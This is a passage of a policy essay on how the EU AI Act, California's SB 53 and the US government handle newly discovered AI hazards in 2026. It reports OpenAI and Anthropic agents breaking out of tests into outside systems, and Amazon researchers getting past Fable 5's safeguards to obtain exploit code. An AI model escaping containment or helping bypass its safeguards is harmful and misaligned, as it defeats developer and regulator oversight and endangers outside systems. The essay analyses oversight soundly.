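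None of these conditions names a specific hazard, so a newly discovered one can be a systemic risk without any change to the law. The word "actual" also means that unforeseeable harm counts once it has happened. The first condition is harder to meet. A developer could argue that chatbots that encourage delusions pose no systemic risk, because a chatbot doesn't have to be especially capable to agree with its user.

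### Adding to the list of high-risk uses

The Act also regulates what people use AI for. It lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The Commission can add a use by delegated act, without a new law, if the use falls within one of these areas and is at least as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already on the list.

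The Commission compares the dangers using eleven criteria, including how independently the system acts, how many people it could harm, whether those people can avoid depending on it, whether anyone can reverse its mistakes, and whether it has already caused harm or serious concern. Because the Commission compares a new use with a listed one, it does not have to estimate a probability from scratch. The safety team in the release example could similarly judge the third hazard by comparing it with misuse.

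The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that prices life and health insurance, but not home insurance. The Commission could arguably add home insurance as another essential service. Adding companion chatbots would require new legislation, because the Commission can only add uses that fall within the list's eight areas, and companion chatbots fit none of them.

A delegated act can take months. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this to six. The omnibus also postponed the duties for listed uses to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As with nuclear plants, the rules are hardest to apply to hazards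 in existing systems that don't change.

The Commission must consider every year whether to change the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must consider adding new areas to the high-risk list less often, by August 2028 and every four years after that. If somebody discovered a hazard outside the list's eight areas in September 2028, the next scheduled review of the areas would be in 2032, although the Commission can propose an amendment at any time.

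The omnibus shows how long an amendment can take. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, and the ban took effect on December 2. The process took just over a year, but lawmakers were responding to systems that people already used widely.

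Under the omnibus, organisations that want to certify AI systems must specify which types they will assess, using a list of codes. The last code is a catch-all for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An organisation can therefore get permission to assess a new technology before that technology has its own code.

### How developers have to look for other risks

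A developer can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that it is managing systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way.

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) specifies four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have a separate duty to look for others:

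1. The developer lists risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to take account of incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from regulators and their scientific advisers.
2. It examines each risk, including how fast the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and which of the model's abilities, tendencies or tools could cause it.
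3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
4. It writes scenarios for each systemic risk, estimates the risk, and decides whether it is acceptable.

If a risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the developer repeats this until every identified risk is acceptable.

The code also includes public mental health among its examples of risks to consider in the first step. A signatory that had never thought of chatbot psychosis would therefore have a reason to look for something like it.

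The developer has to define measurable levels of risk for the four specified risks, but it can use different criteria for any other systemic risk if measurable levels don't suit. OpenAI, as a signatory, might therefore have to manage a risk under the code even if its own framework still leaves that risk in a research category.

The code also nearly matches the test proposed earlier for reopening old estimates. A signatory must update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. The code gives the example of a development that undermines the validity of earlier tests, which would include learning that the model recognises them. The signatory must also review its whole framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one suggests that the risks from its own model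 are unacceptable.

The third step is the weak point because the developer decides for itself whether a new risk is systemic. Incident reporting leaves less to the developer's judgement. The law firm BCLP notes that developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since these categories mostly describe the harm, a developer has to report an incident even if it doesn't know what kind of hazard caused it.

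### Alerts from outside experts

A developer may miss or dismiss a hazard, so the Act gives independent experts a way to report it. The European Commission has recruited 60 of them to a scientific panel. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, they can send a "qualified alert" with their reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office can then investigate but doesn't have to, and the Act sets no deadline for a response.

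This route best suits hazards that experts have described but companies have left out. However, it took a long time to set up. The Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full powers a year later (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for about ten of those twelve months.

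The panel has since become active. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes November discussions on the code's four specified risks (cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control), as well as on evaluations and wider social risks. Members could also propose other topics, which may matter more for finding new kinds of risk.

### From a first finding to an enforceable duty

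Suppose that on March 1, 2027 a developer discovers that copies of its model, managing money for different customers, tend to sell the same assets at the same moment. This could cause a market crash. The developer has signed the code and sells the model in the EU, and none of the four specified risks clearly covers the problem. (The case is invented.)

If the risk is systemic, no one has to write a new rule, because the developer already has a duty to assess and reduce it. The Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2, 2026. But nobody has yet agreed that simultaneous selling is a systemic risk or decided what the developer should do about it.

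Suppose the developer takes six weeks to work through the code's steps, concludes that the risk is systemic, and updates its report. It must then get the update to the AI Office within five business days. If the developer had decided the risk was not systemic, the AI Office might not have learned of it until a panel member or another researcher found the same problem.

The AI Office can then request documents and test the model itself. If its evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, it can require safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The developer has no specific, enforceable duty to deal with simultaneous selling until this point. If it ignores an order, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

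The Act sets no overall time limit for this, but the Commission's first case gives some idea of the pace. About 12 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Commission sent the company requests for information. After four and a half months, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. At that pace, proceedings over simultaneous selling would begin in September 2027 at the earliest, and any order would come later.

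| Route | Whom it binds | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own search under the code | The developer | No fixed limit; the AI Office gets an updated report within five business days |
| Alert from the scientific panel | Nobody | No deadline for a response |
| Order from the Commission | One developer | No fixed limit; more than four and a half months in the first case |
| Delegated act adding a high-risk use | Every company that sells or deploys AI for that use | Drafting, then up to six months; duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
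| New legislation | Anyone the law names | Just over a year for the ban on sexual images |

An order would bind only one developer, although others might have the same problem, but it could at least be revised. Under the omnibus, when a developer's commitments concern an AI product built on its own model, the AI Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially. A newly discovered hazard could well count as such a change. The developer can also ask the AI Office to reopen the case, but the AI Office decides, so the developer cannot loosen a commitment by itself.

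### Agents that left their tests

The Commission's first case began with incidents that the developers themselves had disclosed. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's had gained access to three outside organisations. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that researchers had "long warned" about the conditions that came together at OpenAI. Loss of control and cyberattacks are also two of the code's four specified risks. The legal argument is therefore about whether the Act covers testing at all.

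According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. The Office then asked them to describe every case in which their models had broken out, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. Asking about every case makes sense, because members of the EU's scientific panel fear that many incidents go unreported. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

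The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that this clearly exempts the two companies' tests and that the law "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

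Two further points favour the Commission, though neither side makes them in the reported remarks. The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would be strange if it disregarded everything before release. And GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the breach, so its test came after its release. But most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, and the exemption looks much stronger for that model. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory.

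The official's interpretation would also make liability depend on luck. If two companies ran the same careless test and only one model escaped, only the company whose model escaped would be liable. The threat of a fine would still encourage both to be careful. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If a series of tests had a 1% chance of leading to that fine, the company would gain by spending up to €6 million on preventing an escape. But the AI Office could not demand better containment before a model escaped.

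Lawmakers could settle the question by narrowing the exemption, for example by excluding tests of models that can attack outside systems. Their first chance was the omnibus, which left the exemption unchanged. Parliament had approved it five weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

### California's closed list

California's law, SB 53, has no such exemption. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has additional rules for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

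As signed, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
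- evade the control of its developer or user.

If copies of a model all sold shares at once and caused a crash, it would not count, however large the crash. It is none of these three things, and the law does not treat a fall in share prices as property damage. Chatbot psychosis would not count either, partly because its harm is spread over many separate conversations. Lawmakers can still address a hazard missing from a closed list through another law, as California did for some of the dangers of companion chatbots in SB 243.

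California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must say what would lead them to update it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer could add new hazards to the framework, but the threat of a penalty gives it a reason to put them in a separate policy that the state cannot enforce.

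Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It is unclear whether they would have to report an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Without an injury or a catastrophe, it would count only if the model had used deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, it would not count if the developer had designed the test to bring out that deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue either way.

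However, the law clearly covers the danger that led to the breach. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. In this case, California's closed list may cover more than the EU's open definition because California did not exempt the stage at which the hazard appeared.

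Under the law, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine who has to comply. The law doesn't require anyone to reconsider its definition of "catastrophic risk", which sets out the hazards it covers.

The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents in 2027, but these won't make up for the missing review. Developers don't have to report incidents that fall outside the law's definitions, so the summaries could leave those incidents out and make the definitions look complete. If somebody did notice a gap, the legislature would have to amend the law. SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, roughly as long as the EU's ban on sexual images.

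### What certainty costs

In return for these gaps, California's developers can read the three items before training a model and know which hazards the state expects them to manage. A developer in the EU might have to defend itself over a hazard that no official had mentioned. The Commission can fine it only for an intentional or negligent violation, which should protect a developer that could not have known about the hazard. But the developer still has to guess how much searching for hazards would be enough to show that it wasn't negligent.

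An open definition can also make developers spend money on hazards that turn out not to exist. Suppose safeguards against a suspected hazard cost 1, and a real hazard has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 500, for an expected loss of 5. A law that requires safeguards against every suspected hazard is worthwhile only if more than one in five is real. If the law first requires a study that costs 0.1 and reliably identifies the real hazards, developers pay for safeguards only where they need them, and the law is worthwhile if more than one in forty suspected hazards is real. Studies of a new hazard will rarely be so reliable, but requiring developers to investigate every suspected hazard still costs much less than requiring safeguards against every one.

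California could therefore keep its three items for the duties that carry penalties, and add a duty to investigate and report any other hazard that could kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The law already contains those figures, so developers would know how serious a hazard had to be for the new duty to apply, even if nobody had named it.

The EU has the opposite problem, and could give developers more notice by publishing its reasons whenever it decides whether a hazard is systemic. The first developer affected would still face some uncertainty, but the others could read the decision and check their own models. The omnibus already requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on violations and binding commitments for the AI products it supervises. The EU could extend that requirement to every decision about a new systemic risk.

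## How the United States government acted without a rule in 2026

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. Federal officials learned of a danger from new AI models twice in 2026, and both times they had no published procedure for responding. In June they forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. In December they warned the public that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography, after reportedly asking those companies to pause their research.

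### Ten days from a voluntary framework to a compulsory withdrawal

The first attempt at a procedure was the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a voluntary framework. AI developers would give officials access to their models for up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the framework focuses on advanced hacking abilities and other threats to national security.

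The order expressly stated that it created no licensing requirement. The legal journal Just Security points out that mandatory licensing would have needed a basis in statute, and that the order invoked none.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to use in defending computer systems. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic cited by the Miami Herald.

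Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department probably relied on its power to send an "is informed" letter, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Such a letter makes a company apply for an export licence immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The Harvard Law Review confirms that the department used this power, based on the text of the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16.

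Officials had used these letters to block chip sales to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. It is unclear whether a company "exports" anything when someone abroad sends its model a question. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law didn't cover it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary.

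### What Amazon's researchers found

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. In Anthropic's later tests,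 every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

The letter did name a general danger. It warned of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to Reuters, which obtained a copy (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*).

Part of the dispute is about how strongly a minor hole in a model's safeguards suggests a serious one. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials had given a 5% chance to Fable 5 having a serious hole, and that testers find a minor hole in 95% of models with a serious one. If they also find a minor hole in 80% of models without a serious one, Amazon's report of a minor hole should raise the 5% only to about 6%. If they find one in just 20% of those models, the report should raise it to 20%. Anthropic's view is close to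 the first case, because it believes every safeguard in the industry has minor holes. Officials have not published an estimate.

Ordinary conditionalisation is enough for this calculation because the hazard was not new. Anthropic had built the filters to prevent this kind of misuse, and had warned at launch that perfect protection was probably impossible. The size of the hazard was disputed, and the officials responded with a legal power that nobody had applied to it before.

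### An unexplained test for lifting the order

On June 26, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which officials wrote that they had evaluated "diversion risks", the export control term for the risk that a product reaches people who shouldn't have it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, again citing diversion risks, and Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1.

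By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had also promised to give officials early access to future models and to tell them quickly about serious bypasses.

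Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. If they lifted the restrictions because of the filter, another company would want to know whether blocking 95% of attempts would have been enough. If they did so because of the promises, the order had become a way to obtain cooperation as well as a response to the finding.

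Anthropic acknowledged that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a bypass, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The companies would score each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. But that criterion measures marginal risk, so it would miss a danger that every public model already poses.

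### Licensing in practice

OpenAI soon received a request too, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had already made this argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Officials were deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when its developer could release it. No single step amounted to licensing, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat the government's request as optional.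 The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June.

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on August 1, but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that on September 1 the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for information about the framework, including which companies were taking part and what legal authority it rested on. In mid-October, Conner wrote that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered.

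Real licensing systems usually give applicants more information. The NRC can refuse a change to a nuclear plant, but the owner can read the eight criteria beforehand, and the NRC gives public notice of an application. An AI company's competitors and customers cannot learn from its case in the same way. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

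Some secrecy is reasonable. If officials published their test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn what the government was looking for. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish which models the tests cover, what standard a model has to meet, and how a company can appeal.

### The warning about cryptography

The second episode began in private that summer. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused it.

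The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, and that it wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

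On December 2, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced in a joint statement that advanced AI models had solved mathematical problems with implications for cryptography. *NSA and Tech Giants Urge Rapid Encryption Upgrades After Undisclosed AI Discoveries* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies joined the NSA in urging organisations to upgrade their security faster.

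The three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the danger is serious but not imminent. A bank deciding how quickly to replace its systems would still have needed a clearer answer.

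On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They also brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, from several years away to the first half of 2027. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

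### An old hazard with a new cause

The failure of cryptography was already a familiar hazard, and the new part was that AI models had found the weaknesses. The nuclear rule for malfunctions would not count this as a new type either, because the result would be the same as if a quantum computer had broken the encryption. The planned safeguard also works against both causes. (The comparison with the nuclear rule is an inference.)

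Suppose a hospital had already planned to replace its encryption by 2033 because it expected that no quantum computer could break its current encryption before then. That forecast did not cover what AI could do, so the hospital should reconsider the deadline under the test proposed earlier for reopening old estimates. It should also consider data that attackers have already copied, because new encryption will not protect those copies.

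The companies' safety frameworks covered the discovery only partly, if at all. OpenAI's framework tracks cybersecurity, and an ability to break widely used encryption could plausibly help a model reach the framework's Critical threshold. Anthropic's threshold table has no row for hacking. Capability thresholds mainly determine what a company does with a model, but here the findings were dangerous too. A company can secure its model and still have its research notes stolen. The joint statement does not mention either framework.

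The June executive order came closer, because it created a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. But a weakness in the mathematics that software relies on can affect many programs at once, and replacing that mathematics takes much longer than fixing one program.

### Whether to pause the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in Fortune on December 4 that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their statement and added that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

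The intelligence officials' fear of theft is a counterargument. How much weight it deserves may depend on whether defenders already know about the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adversary has a 2% chance each month of learning about a serious weakness through its own work, and a 3% chance if American companies do research that it could steal. Defenders need 36 months to replace their encryption at the normal pace, but only 12 if they know about the weakness.

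| What the companies do | Chance that an adversary has the weakness before defenders finish |
|---|---|
| Never look for weaknesses | 52% |
| Find one, report it and continue the research | 31% |
| Find one, report it and then pause | 22% |

In this example, Goldwasser's argument is strong against a ban on looking, but weaker against a pause after the companies have reported a discovery. However, the example rests on two assumptions that favor the pause. The first is that pausing removes the risk of theft, though a spy could still steal the existing findings. The second is that further research would reveal nothing defenders needed to know, such as a flaw in the replacement. The small team that the NSA reportedly wanted could keep looking for such flaws while giving spies fewer people to target.

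### What a standing procedure would have changed

Improvising had advantages. In June, officials acted within three days of the models' release, and they could reverse their decision because the models ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A temporary stop is a sensible precaution when nobody can yet estimate the danger. In December, the government and the companies gave organisations a replacement to move to without revealing how to exploit the weaknesses. VandeHei calls their cooperation "smart, proactive thinking".

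But the June order did not fit the finding well. It named only foreigners, though citizens could use the same bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, although the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were Fable 5's. Axios reports that the withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

Outsiders also had no way to check whether the hazard was the real reason for the order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials may have acted in good faith, but a written standard would have made it easier for them to show it. Just Security warns that private, one-off orders leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

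A standing procedure could have let the Commerce Department stop Fable 5 just as quickly. The procedure could then have required officials to give Anthropic their evidence in writing within two days, and an independent laboratory to check within a week whether other public models could do the same. If other models could, officials would have had to lift the order, extend it to them, or explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous. Anthropic would also have known what its new filter had to achieve. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

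In the cryptography case, the companies reported their findings without a procedure, so having one would have helped more later, when officials had to decide what to do. It could have made one office responsible for publishing a single assessment of the threat and deciding which banks, software makers and allied governments to warn early. It could also have specified who may request a pause, how long the pause lasts and whether a company can refuse. The government could have published these rules while keeping the weaknesses secret.

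Predictable rules might also encourage companies to report hazards. Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of a model made by a company it had invested in, and other companies may now hesitate to report a similar discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI still reported the cryptographic weaknesses, but they had their own systems to protect. A company that finds a hazard only in its own product has less reason to report it if it can't tell whether officials will ask for a repair or shut the product down.
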